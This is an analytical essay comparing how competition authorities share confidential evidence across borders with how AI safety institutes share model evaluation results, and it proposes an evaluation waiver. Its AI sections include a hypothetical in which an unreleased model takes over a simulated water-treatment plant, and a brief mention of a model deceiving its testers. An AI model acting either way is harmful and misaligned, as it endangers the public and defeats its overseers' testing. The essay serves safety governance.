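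The EU's first second-generation agreement, signed with Switzerland in May 2013, took effect in December 2014. It lets the two sides exchange evidence they already hold if both are investigating the same or related conduct. Neither may use the other's evidence to punish individuals, which removes one of the worries that held back agreements with the United States.

In September 2020, agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the *Multilateral Mutual Assistance and Cooperation Framework for Competition Authorities*. The framework is not binding and gives them no new powers to share protected evidence, but it includes a model agreement they can adapt. Under that agreement, an agency could ask a counterpart to question a witness or search an office, and the counterpart would try to give a first answer within 14 days.

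| | US agreements under the 1994 Act | EU–Switzerland (2013) | 2020 model agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the evidence | Antitrust enforcement; other uses only with consent and for an important law enforcement purpose | Same or related conduct, for the purpose in the request; no penalties for individuals | The investigation in the request; other uses need the sender's consent |
| Leniency applicants | DOJ policy is to share their information only if they agree | Written consent needed | No specific rule |
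| Privilege | Agencies cannot compel privileged evidence for a foreign counterpart | Agencies do not exchange evidence if privilege would bar its use | Agencies try not to request or send it, and restrict its use if they receive it |
| Right to refuse | If helping would not be in the public interest | Sharing is always optional | If the request would strain resources, break the law or harm important interests |

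The missing rule on leniency could matter a great deal. A company will hesitate to confess to the Australian authority if the confession might be passed to a country where the company has no immunity. Sharing such evidence might help win one foreign case but discourage many future confessions. Under the 2020 model, an agency can protect leniency applicants by refusing a request or attaching conditions, but applicants would have to trust its policy.

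Under the model agreement, an agency must consult its counterpart before refusing a request and explain its reasons afterwards. It must normally give the sender 14 days' notice before disclosing the evidence it received, for example to the accused company or in court. If someone discloses or uses the evidence without authorisation, the sender can end the agreement immediately.

Governments still have to turn the model into agreements. Blakes' *Canadian Competition Bureau signs onto cooperation framework with Five Eyes counterparts* explains that in Canada these must be mutual legal assistance treaties, which the foreign ministry negotiates. The DOJ lists no American agreement based on the model. The DOJ's announcement of the signing, *Assistant Attorney General Makan Delrahim Signs Antitrust Cooperation Framework*, describes the model as a template for criminal cases and for civil cases outside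 the American merger notification system, so an agreement based on it would not remove the need for waivers in the dialysis merger.

### The EU–UK agreement of 2026

Britain and the EU signed a more cautious agreement on 25 February 2026, according to Mazzantini's *EU and UK sign competition cooperation agreement* (2026). The EU published it in its Official Journal on 19 October (InfoEUROPA, *Acuerdo entre la Unión Europea y Gran Bretaña normas de competencia*, 2026). It covers the British authority's cooperation with the authorities of individual EU countries as well as with the Commission, which Van Bael & Bellis' *EU UK Competition Cooperation Agreement signed* (2026) describes as a novelty.

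The agreement requires authorities to notify each other of enforcement that is likely to affect the other side's important interests, soon after their first public step in the case. If the enforcement might harm those interests, the authorities must look for an "appropriate accommodation" (White & Case's *Bridging the Channel*).

The agreement changes less about how authorities share company secrets. A&L Goodbody's *EU UK Competition Cooperation Agreement is signed* quotes the clause requiring written consent unless domestic law allows an authority to share without it. The Commission's press release mentions only the need for consent, while Van Bael & Bellis point out the exception. How much the exception matters in practice depends on how many national laws allow such sharing. The dialysis companies should still expect to be asked for waivers.

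### Positive comity

Under positive comity, an authority that cannot get evidence from abroad can ask the authority that has access to it to take the case. Under negative comity, the older form, an authority only considers whether its own enforcement would harm another country's interests.

The United States and the European Commission included both forms of comity in their cooperation agreement of September 1991. France argued that the Commission had no power to conclude the agreement alone, and the Court of Justice agreed in 1994, so the EU had to approve it again in 1995. Under the agreement's positive comity clause, if anticompetitive conduct in Europe harms important American interests, the American agencies can ask the Commission to act. The Commission decides whether to act and reports the result. The American agencies remain free to bring their own case.

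A second agreement, in June 1998, addressed the risk that both sides would pursue the same case. The agency that makes a request will normally suspend its own investigation if the conduct does not directly harm its consumers, or if it takes place mainly in the other side's territory and is aimed mainly at that territory. The other agency must devote adequate resources to the case, make its best efforts and keep its counterpart informed. The agreement excludes mergers because agencies cannot put a merger review on hold while another authority works.

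In 1997 the DOJ used the 1991 agreement to ask the Commission to investigate a complaint by Sabre, one of the largest computer reservation systems. American travel agents and airlines used these systems to compare and book flights. Sabre belonged to the parent company of American Airlines and wanted to expand in Europe, where its main rival was Amadeus, whose owners included Air France, Iberia and Lufthansa. Sabre said that European airlines gave it less complete flight information and fewer booking functions than they gave Amadeus. The Commission sent Air France formal objections in March 1999 and closed the case in July 2000, after Air France had agreed to give Sabre terms equivalent to those of Amadeus. Sabre had reached similar agreements with Lufthansa and the Scandinavian airline SAS.

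Sabre got much of what it wanted, but only after more than three years, a long time for a company trying to enter a market. The public record shows no later formal request between the EU and the United States, although the United States signed a further positive comity agreement with Canada in 2004.

A company can usually complain directly to a foreign authority without its own government making a request. An agency that asks a foreign counterpart to act gives up control of the case but remains answerable at home if nothing happens. The counterpart has to find staff for a case that may mainly benefit foreign companies, and it can act only if the conduct breaks its own law. Such requests, known as positive comity, therefore do not help where the two countries disagree about what is illegal.

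Agencies can also divide the work informally. In 1996 the DOJ let the Commission lead the investigation of contracts that the market research company A.C. Nielsen used in several countries, because the contracts mainly affected Europe and the Commission was ready to act. The company changed its practices and the DOJ closed its own investigation, so a formal request would have added little.

### The European Competition Network

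Authorities inside the EU can do much more. Since May 2004, the Commission and the national authorities have jointly enforced the EU's rules on cartels and abuse of dominance under Regulation 1/2003, cooperating through the European Competition Network (ECN).

Suppose the Belgian authority suspects that makers of wooden pallets have fixed prices across several EU countries. Under Article 11, it must inform the Commission in writing before or immediately after its first formal investigative step, and it can also inform the other national authorities. At least 30 days before it orders the companies to stop, it must send the Commission a summary of the case and its planned decision. The Commission can comment or open its own proceedings. If it opens proceedings, the Belgian authority loses its power to apply the EU rules to the case.

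Article 12 of the EU's Regulation 1/2003 allows the Belgian authority to send emails it has seized to its Dutch counterpart, which can use them as evidence. Neither authority needs a waiver. Before this law, national authorities could make only limited use even of the Commission's evidence. In 1992 the Court of Justice ruled that if banks had given information to the Commission, Spain's authority could not use it as proof against them, though it could use it to justify opening an investigation.

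Article 12 also limits the Dutch authority to using the emails to apply competition law, and only on the subject for which the Belgians collected them. It can use them to punish an individual only if Belgian law provides for similar penalties, or if the Belgians collected them with the same protection for individuals' defence rights as Dutch law requires. If only the second condition applies, the emails cannot support a prison sentence. Under a 2004 Commission notice, an authority may pass on a leniency applicant's confession only if the applicant consents, has also applied for leniency with the receiving authority for the same cartel, or receives a written promise that that authority will not use the material to penalise it.

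The ECN has two advantages over a voluntary network. Its members learn about each other's cases automatically, whereas agencies elsewhere may not know that a counterpart is investigating the same companies. They can also share evidence without the suspect's consent. Article 12 allows authorities to share evidence but does not oblige them to, so they still need to trust each other.

The same authorities share evidence less freely when they review mergers, because Regulation 1/2003 does not cover them. A merger too small for the Commission to review may need clearance from several national authorities, which apply different national laws. They therefore wrote a voluntary text, the EU Merger Working Group's *Best Practices on Cooperation between EU National Competition Authorities in Merger Review* (2011). The Belgian and Dutch authorities can freely exchange seized emails about pallets, but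 if two pallet makers wanted to merge, the authorities would generally ask the companies to waive confidentiality.

Britain's departure from the EU provides a second comparison. Its competition authority had the powers in Articles 11 and 12 until the end of 2020. More than five years later, Britain and the EU signed an agreement that restores a duty to notify but generally requires consent to exchange confidential evidence. The people and their working relationships had not changed much, so the legal framework explains most of the difference.

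The ECN would be hard for other governments to copy because its members apply the same substantive rules, the Court of Justice settles what those rules mean, and the Commission can take over a case. Few countries outside the EU would accept all three. Denmark, Iceland, Norway and Sweden have a more modest multilateral agreement from 2001, listed in an OECD inventory.

### How often agencies cooperate

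The OECD and the ICN jointly surveyed competition authorities in 2012 and 2019, and OECD/ICN (2021) compares the answers. In the 2012 survey, 31% of respondents had no experience of cooperating on cases in roughly the previous five years. In the 2019 survey, which covered the period since 2012, the figure was 9%.

Most of the growth came from occasional cooperation. The share of authorities that had cooperated on one to five cases rose from 37% to 52%, while the share that had cooperated on more than five rose only from 33% to 35%. ICN (2018), a report on the earlier 2012 survey, had already concluded that relatively few agencies cooperated regularly.

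Even the increase in occasional cooperation may partly reflect differences between the two surveys. The second covered a slightly longer period, and some of the respondents were different. Only 62 authorities answered in 2019, slightly less than half of the ICN's members, and an agency that never works with others has less reason to respond. These figures also exclude cooperation within regional networks such as the ECN, so they understate how much European authorities work together.

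Authorities cooperated most on mergers, as expected given that companies are more willing to sign waivers in merger cases. Authorities usually started cooperating after a formal investigation had begun, though some wanted to start earlier.

The respondents also rated the obstacles they face, with about 30 answering on each.

| Obstacle | Authorities rating it highly important |
|---|---|
| Legal limits | 61% |
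| No waiver | 45% |
| Low willingness to cooperate | 39% |
| Lack of resources or time | 38% |
| Not knowing another agency was involved | 35% |
| Lack of trust | 30% |
| Different legal standards | 22% |
| Language or culture | 12% |
| Time zones | 3% |

No authority considered legal limits unimportant. But low willingness and lack of trust also ranked well above language as obstacles, so changing the law would not be enough everywhere. According to OECD/ICN, even agencies that can legally exchange evidence generally need a strong relationship first, which they often build through informal contacts.

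Governments have mostly signed agreements that leave the legal limits in place. Between the two surveys, they added about 45 bilateral first-generation agreements but only a few second-generation ones. Bilateral agreements were the most widely available legal basis for cooperation, yet respondents relied more on national law, waivers, multilateral agreements and letters rogatory (formal requests for judicial help from another country). This makes sense because agencies can already discuss public facts and their own thinking without a bilateral agreement, and a first-generation one lets them share little more.

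The ICN's latest project, *Making Enforcement Cooperation Effective*, deals with the obstacles that agencies can tackle themselves. The Greek, Italian and Portuguese authorities led it during the network's 2025–26 year. They drew on members' experience and OECD work to draft a checklist of good practices and a set of hypothetical cases, which members discussed in Manila in May 2026. Earlier, in January, the group behind the ICN's framework on fair procedures held a webinar where officials and lawyers discussed how to protect confidential information while cooperating abroad and giving accused companies a fair defence (ICN).

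A checklist can help an agency find the right contact, ask for waivers early and align its timetable with another agency's. This should be most useful to authorities that have cooperated on only a few cases. Legislators would have to change national law to remove the legal limits that respondents rated most important.

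## How AI institutes share evaluation results

When a merging company lets one competition authority pass its documents to another, it signs a standard waiver that sets out the terms. AI institutes do not appear to have published anything similar. They share testing methods fairly freely, but whether they can share more sensitive material depends largely on their agreements with developers, few of which are public.

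### What an institute could share

Suppose the UK's AI Security Institute tests an unreleased model from a Californian developer, and the model takes control of a simulated water-treatment plant with its safeguards switched off. The institute's file would include the test software and settings, the tasks, and the model's success rate. It would also include the login details for the model, the developer's confidential description of its safeguards, and a transcript showing how the attack worked. If the model had reached the real internet during the test, the file would also contain an incident report.

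| Information | Who could be harmed if it leaked | What mainly governs sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, such as testing software and grading rules | Few people, unless the methods show how to draw out dangerous abilities | The institute's own policy; memoranda between institutes |
| Test questions | Evaluators, if developers train models on the questions; the public, if the questions contain weapons knowledge | The institute's own policy; secrecy law if the questions are classified |
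| Scores | The developer, especially before release | Agreements with the developer |
| Access to an unreleased model | The developer; the public, if the safeguards are off | The developer's consent |
| Developers' secrets, such as model weights | The developer, if a rival gets them; the public, if criminals do | Agreements with the developer; trade secrets law |
| Details of dangerous capabilities | People whom an attacker could target | Secrecy law; agreements with the developer |
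| Incident reports | The developer, the organisation affected, or the institute that ran the test | Reporting rules where they exist; confidentiality terms |

An item can become less sensitive over time. A rival could learn a lot from the success rate a month before release, but much less once anyone can buy access to the model. The transcript, however, could stay dangerous for years if water plant operators are slow to fix the weakness.

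Secrecy laws add penalties to these agreements. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. Britain's Official Secrets Act covers damaging disclosures about defence and security, among other subjects. Both governments can also classify results that bear on national security, so that only people with the right clearance can see them, even if the developer would allow wider sharing.

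### What the American and British agreements allow

The two institutes agreed to cooperate on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary of their memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they intend to share information across all their activities "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". A developer's contract with one institute can therefore prevent it from sharing information with the other.

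In the first two years, developers seem to have allowed a good deal of sharing. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that Anthropic gave the British institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and that the American institute also received the test results. That August, the American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to give the companies feedback on safety "in close collaboration" with the British institute, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Both institutes later tested the two companies' safeguards. The companies supplied software and details of the safeguards that were not public, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with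 frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

The British government has published its own memoranda with three developers. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and the institute continue their joint research on capabilities and security risks. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) raises the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information. In the 36-month *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), Google DeepMind went further and promised the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models.

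None of the three documents has a clause on passing results to a foreign institute. They are not legally binding, and each allows for separate binding agreements. The terms on what the British institute may share are therefore probably in contracts that outsiders cannot read.

The American institute has since renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. When NIST announced this in May 2026, it described sharing within the American government. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and a task force of national security experts gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and are partly meant to help the government understand international competition in AI. The announcement does not mention Britain or any other foreign partner. The agreements may still permit sharing abroad, but NIST no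 longer publicised it.

In September 2026 the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give their newest models to the British institute until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico reporting summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The models had gone on sale that week, so the British institute lost the chance to test them before release. A senior American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model. By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

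Merger waivers don't raise this problem. The US government does not normally ask an American company to keep its documents from the European Commission, and the Commission could demand them even if it did. The British institute had no right to the models, and as far as is known, the American institute had not promised to share its own results in the meantime.

Other pairs of institutes have agreed to exchange less sensitive information. A British–Australian memorandum covers frontier capabilities, evaluation practice and research findings, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*. The Australian Government lists risks, methods, tools and evaluations as subjects of its memorandum with Canada. In their September 2025 technology agreement, the United States and Britain committed their institutes to working towards best practices in measurement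 and exchanging staff (White House, *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*). Seconded officials can learn a great deal that nobody would put in a report, but the host's secrecy rules would still bind them.

### Thurnherr's proposal

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) starts from the two institutes' own interests and proposes rules for what they should share with the rest of the AI network. Sharing could bring other countries' expectations closer to their own, which would spare their developers conflicting demands. It could also earn them trust and help smaller institutes contribute research. But leaks could help rival states or criminals, and developers that lose trust in an institute may stop cooperating with it.

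An institute that expects some benefit from sharing would then ask whether the information includes a company's sensitive material, and whether a leak could advance capabilities research or harm national security. If the answer to both questions is clearly no, the institute shares the information. If the answer to either is clearly yes, it withholds the information from the network for now, though it might share it with a trusted ally. In all other cases, it decides according to domestic priorities.

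| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute | Early research results | Results from before release, while the model is still unreleased |
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Results, once the model is on the market | Access to unreleased models |
| Testing software | Detailed methods, including how to draw out dangerous capabilities | Model weights, training data and other company secrets |
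| Definitions of an AI incident | Risk estimates and capability forecasts | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

The network's work so far fits the first column well. Its members have shared software, agreed on evaluation practices, and run joint exercises on models that were already available.

The proposal's main weakness is that it does not weigh the benefit of sharing against the risk. If sharing has any benefit, the institute asks the two questions, and a single clear yes to either is enough to withhold the finding. In the water-plant case, the finding would be most useful to other governments before release, when they could still warn their own utilities. Under Thurnherr's rules, the institute would treat it like any other unreleased result and keep it from most of the network. It could tell a close ally, but water plants in Kenya or South Korea might run the same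 software.

Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are too broad, since some evaluation results are much more sensitive than others, and suggests that researchers divide them further. The proposal also assumes that the two institutes know more than the rest and need developers' goodwill. If either government made access compulsory, the fear of losing that goodwill would matter less. Sharing has risks other than leaks. Institutes that all adopt one method may miss the same problems, and a research plan is harder to correct after several partners have started to follow it.

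### The Canadian case for openness

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute for the AI network, starts from the opposite default and recommends that evaluators publish as much as they safely can. At a minimum, they should state the purpose of a test, its method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Disclosing conflicts matters for government institutes as well as private testers, since most of them depend on developers for access.

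Evaluators would withhold three kinds of material from the public: datasets with dangerous content, insights from attacking a model if those insights could help criminals, and test questions that developers might use for training. When evaluators withhold a dataset, they should still describe how they built and checked it, and perhaps publish harmless examples. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that holding back a few test questions may not be enough, since developers can use the published ones to generate many similar questions for training. Evaluators may need to keep most of a test private.

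How much to reveal also depends on the audience. The public would get a description of the water-plant test and its result, while the developer would get the full transcript to help it fix the model. Governments and other trusted bodies could receive more than the public "under appropriate controls". The post names the members of the AI network as suitable recipients even for methods of bypassing a model's safeguards, though Thurnherr would share these only case by case.

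The post does not explain what those controls should be. The network's ten members differ in their computer security and secrecy laws, so an evaluator would still have to decide whether to trust each of them. The post also says little about developers' commercial secrets. Its reasons for withholding information mostly concern test design, but an institute's contract may forbid it to publish even the name of an unreleased model. The advice therefore works best for models already on sale.

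Another objection is that selective disclosure makes errors harder to find. Outside researchers cannot repeat a test if the evaluator withholds the questions and the attack method, so they have to trust the institute on the results that matter most. Sharing the full file with one or two other institutes would partly solve this, because they could check the work without publishing it.

### The EU's confidentiality rule

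The EU's AI Office differs from the other institutes because legislation governs what it may share. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act must keep the information they obtain in that work confidential. The rule protects trade secrets, source code, public and national security, and the conduct of investigations. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess a risk and exercise their powers. They must secure the data and delete it when they no longer need it.

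Article 78 also lets the Commission and EU governments exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" of countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements. The two sides must already have a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

This provision does not require the developer's consent. The Commission therefore has more freedom here than under the EU–UK competition agreement of 2026, which generally requires a company's written consent before authorities exchange its secrets. With a suitable arrangement in place, the AI Office could send a foreign regulator a confidential evaluation even if the developer did not want it shared abroad.

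It is unclear whether the EU has concluded any such arrangement for AI. Membership of the AI network would probably not be enough, because its founding statement set no specific mechanisms for cooperation. The British and American institutes also have no regulatory powers, so on a strict reading of "regulatory authorities" the Commission could not use this provision to share with them. It might have to make the arrangement with another body in each country, which could then bring in the institute.

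Another paragraph of Article 78 preserves authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. This could help in an emergency, but it creates no new rights or duties. An official who wanted to send the water-plant transcript to London would still need a legal basis for doing so from elsewhere in law.

### The Paris Declaration

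On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies promised in Paris to make evaluation results easier to compare. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six government signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also says the declaration is open to new endorsements. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

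Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies, but not Google, Meta or xAI. Neither list includes the United States. Of the AI network's ten members, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom appear, so the declaration cannot serve as an agreement among the whole network.

The signatories agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository. They do not define "non-sensitive", set a deadline or say who will run the repository. An institute could keep the promise by publishing only the scores of models already on sale. Those scores would still be useful if they came with the settings and margins of error that the network recommends, because institutes could then compare results without negotiating each exchange.

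The repository could include protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Publishing these in full would conflict with the Canadian advice to withhold from the public any part that would help an attacker, so signatories would have to publish shortened versions or reserve part of the repository for trusted users.

The commitment on incidents is weaker. The signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents consistently and sharing timely information about serious ones, including early signs of serious harm. But they agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The French group CeSIA objected that the text lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. That is a fair description of its legal force. The ICN's recommended practices were not binding either,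 but they contained specific rules that members could use to assess each other, and the Paris text has few such rules.

### Sharing through security channels

Governments already have a route for findings that are too dangerous to publish. On 2 December 2026, three American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, still urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption, but it did not describe the discoveries.

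Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, but he would not name the algorithms. He referred questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

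A discovery disclosed by AI companies to American agencies therefore reached a foreign government before the public knew the details. This happened less than three months after the White House tried to delay British access to new models. Cyber agencies in the two countries have shared secret information about security weaknesses for decades, and both have secure systems and staff with security clearances. An AI institute would have to build much of this itself or borrow it.

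The British and Canadian governments plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes intelligence partners are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four of them belong to the network of AI institutes, whose other six members would need separate arrangements.

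Sharing in secret also limits what the recipient can do. Intelligence partners normally need the sender's permission to pass information on, and Whitehouse's answers were consistent with such a rule. Under such a rule, Britain could prepare its own networks but could not tell a company in Leeds which algorithm to replace. Cryptography is a favourable case because cyber agencies know what to do with a weakness in a code, while evidence that a model deceives its testers has no obvious recipient. Neither Martin nor Matishak and Martin mention any involvement by the AI institutes.

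### Adapting the merger waiver

A developer could fill some of these gaps by consenting to specific exchanges. For example, the Californian developer could allow the British institute to share the water-plant results with Canada's institute. The table adapts the American merger waiver, and its right-hand column is hypothetical.

| Clause | Merger waiver | Evaluation waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One investigation; documents, data, conversations and the agency's analysis | One named model and its later versions until release; scores, settings, logs and the institute's analysis; no weights or login details |
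| Permitted use | The receiving agency can use the material in its own case | The receiving institute can check the results, plan its own tests and advise its government, but not publish |
| Onward transfer | Only the authorities named | Only the institute and departments named, except for a short warning of imminent serious harm |
| Storage | The receiving agency's confidentiality rules | Named staff, secure systems and access records; the attack transcript stays in London |
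| Expiry | With some exceptions, return or destruction when the investigation ends | Scores may be kept after release; other material is destroyed after a fixed period |

The waiver's scope clause has to allow for a model that changes during testing. If the waiver covered only the version the institute first received, the institute would need a new signature each time the developer made a small adjustment. If it covered all future models, the developer would be consenting to the sharing of results about products it had not yet designed. A compromise is to cover later versions of the same model until its release, though the parties would need to agree on when a version becomes a new model.

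The clause on permitted use would be the hardest to negotiate. Canada's institute could use the results to advise ministers, who might then press the developer to delay the release. The EU's AI Office could also use them to support a demand for information or a fine. The developer would want a ban on such use. The AI Office could hardly promise to ignore evidence of a serious danger, but it might agree to obtain its own evidence before taking formal action.

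Limits on passing on shared results need an emergency exception. Without one, Canada's institute might learn from another institute that a model could disable water plants, but not be allowed to warn the people who run them. The warning could describe the threat and the precautions without giving the model's name, its score or the method of attack. The developer should hear about the warning at the same time, or earlier if possible.

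Competition agencies do not sign merger waivers, because the law already obliges them to protect the company documents they hold. An AI institute, however, may hold a developer's information mainly under a contract that the foreign institute is not party to. The receiving institute should therefore sign the evaluation waiver and accept its own duties, such as reporting leaks quickly. It should also explain how it would respond to a request under its country's freedom of information law.

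The end of a merger investigation is a convenient date for destroying documents. But AI models stay in use for months or years, and institutes need old scores to judge whether a successor has become more dangerous. The waiver therefore treats the scores differently from the logs. It also needs a date for destroying records of models that the developer never releases, such as a year after the test.

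### Would a developer sign?

An AI developer lacks a merging company's main reason to sign a waiver. It does not need clearance to release a model in the United States, Britain or Canada, so refusing would not delay the release. Even without a waiver, it gets the most direct benefit of testing, which is the chance to fix vulnerabilities before release. The British institute has found dozens of them, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and the developer can fix them whether or not the institute tells its Canadian counterpart.

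The waiver could still save the developer some work. If Australia, Canada and Japan all wanted to test a model, the developer would have to provide access, answer questions and protect the model three more times. It would probably prefer to send them the British results, provided they accepted those as a substitute. If each institute instead used the results as a starting point for its own tests, the developer would have much less reason to sign the waiver. Companies that signed the Paris Declaration have also promised to support independent evaluation where appropriate, so refusing a narrow waiver might embarrass them.

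The developer's main worry would be a leak to competitors before release. A waiver that took effect on the day of release would largely remove that worry, but other governments would lose the chance to prepare. As a compromise, the waiver could allow a short summary to be shared before release and the full results afterwards. This would also suit the American arrangement for early access, which lasts at most 30 days. If American testers used most of that time, a foreign institute might be able to get only a summary before release.

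Past behaviour suggests that developers will accept limited sharing. Anthropic allowed the American institute to see British results in 2024, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have given the two institutes non-public information about their safeguards. Neither institute had the power to fine them. A developer would probably sign a waiver for Canada or Japan on similar terms.

A developer would have much less reason to sign a waiver letting the British institute share test results with the AI Office, which can impose penalties, than with an institute that cannot. Its position would be closer to that of a cartel suspect, which avoids giving one authority evidence that another could use to penalise it. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Office can demand much of the information anyway. A developer that expects such a demand might prefer to hand over the British results with an explanation,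 especially if this spared it a second round of tests.

Even a willing developer might need its government's approval. In September, the British institute's access depended on a request from the White House, and a waiver signed by Anthropic or OpenAI would not have overridden it. For unreleased American models, the institutes would therefore need an understanding between governments as well as a waiver from the company. That understanding could simply be a promise that the American institute will send its partners a summary whenever the US government asks a developer to hold a model back.

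## When competition authorities reached conflicting decisions

Competition authorities have better legal means of sharing evidence than AI institutes do, but they can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. American and European officials cooperated in reviewing Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas in 1997 and General Electric's bid for Honeywell in 2001, and reached different conclusions about both. In 2023 Britain blocked Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard, the European Commission approved it with conditions, and an American judge refused to stop it. In all three cases the companies needed every large jurisdiction to allow the deal, so the strictest authority had the most influence over the result.

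### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

On 14 December 1996 Boeing, the world's largest maker of passenger jets, agreed to buy McDonnell Douglas, the third largest. Both were American companies that also built military aircraft. The only other maker of large passenger jets was Airbus, a consortium of four European companies, two of which belonged to governments. Boeing and McDonnell Douglas sold enough in Europe to need the European Commission's approval. They notified the Commission of the merger on 18 February 1997, and it opened an in-depth investigation on 19 March.

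The Commission sent its formal objections on 21 May. Boeing (1997) replied that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should take the lead, because the case "so obviously concerns key U.S. interests", including defence. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997* (1997) describes how the two authorities kept each other informed under the comity clauses of their 1991 agreement. On 26 June the Commission sent Washington its preliminary conclusions and asked the FTC to consider Europe's interest in competition between aircraft makers. The FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, promised to do so the same day. On 1 July the FTC closed its investigation, with one of its five commissioners dissenting. She thought reasonable people could disagree about whether an adequate remedy existed, but she would have pursued the matter further. The Commission announced that the American decision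 did not change its serious concerns, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Europe Still Fretting Over Boeing Merger Despite Approval Of Deal*.

The two authorities agreed on the most important fact, that McDonnell Douglas could no longer compete in passenger jets. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) interviewed more than forty airlines, and nearly all of them held this view. The European Commission also concluded that the company's civil aircraft business was "no longer a real force in the market" on its own. This was enough for the FTC to allow the merger, because American law prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and McDonnell Douglas was providing little of it.

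EU law then prohibited mergers that created or strengthened a dominant position and so significantly impeded competition. The Commission therefore also considered what Boeing would gain. Boeing's share of outstanding orders for large passenger jets, by value, would rise from 64% to 70%, and its share of the jets in service from 60% to 84%. The larger fleet would bring it into regular contact with 85 airlines that did not yet fly its aircraft. Boeing would also acquire skilled engineers and roughly double its revenue from government-funded research on military aircraft, some of which it could apply to passenger jets. Airbus would find it harder to compete, even though McDonnell Douglas itself was no longer much of a rival.

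Both authorities disliked Boeing's recent contracts with American Airlines, Delta and Continental, which committed the airlines to buying only Boeing jets for twenty years. The FTC estimated that the contracts closed about 11% of the world market to other manufacturers. It called them "potentially troubling" and promised to monitor them. The Commission put the figure at 13% of aircraft not yet ordered, and thought the merger would help Boeing win more such contracts. The three airlines had some of the largest McDonnell Douglas fleets, so they would depend on the merged company for spare parts.

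By July the dispute had become political. On 13 July the US defence and justice departments warned the Commission that a prohibition could harm American defence interests. They added that if Boeing had to sell McDonnell Douglas's civil business, the buyer would probably fail to keep it going as an independent manufacturer. Three days later the Commission told Boeing that it had recommended against the merger, as FlightGlobal reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Tries to Put Brakes on EU-U.S. Feud* warned that a veto could lead to American retaliation and even a trade war. When the two sides reached a deal on 23 July, President Clinton welcomed the consolidation of the defence industry and the preservation of 14,000 jobs (White House, *Statement by the President on EU Approval of Boeing-McDonnell Douglas Merger*, 1997).

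The Commission formally approved the merger on 30 July in return for promises from Boeing. The company would not enforce the exclusive terms of its contracts with the three airlines, and would sign no new exclusive contracts for ten years unless a competitor offered one first. It would keep the McDonnell Douglas civil business in a separate legal entity for ten years. It would license patents from government-funded work to other aircraft makers, and would not use spare parts to pressure airlines into buying its jets.

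The American interventions may have affected this outcome. The Commission dropped its concerns about fighter aircraft and did not require Boeing to sell the civil business. But it also had its own reasons for both choices. It had not established that the merger would create or strengthen a dominant position in defence, and it had looked for a buyer for the civil business and found none.

### General Electric and Honeywell

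General Electric (GE) agreed to buy Honeywell on 22 October 2000 for about $42 billion. GE made large jet engines, and Honeywell made smaller engines and much of the equipment inside an aircraft, such as the electronic systems for navigation and communication (avionics). The US Department of Justice opened its investigation shortly afterwards. The companies notified the Commission of the deal on 5 February 2001, and the Commission began an in-depth review on 1 March.

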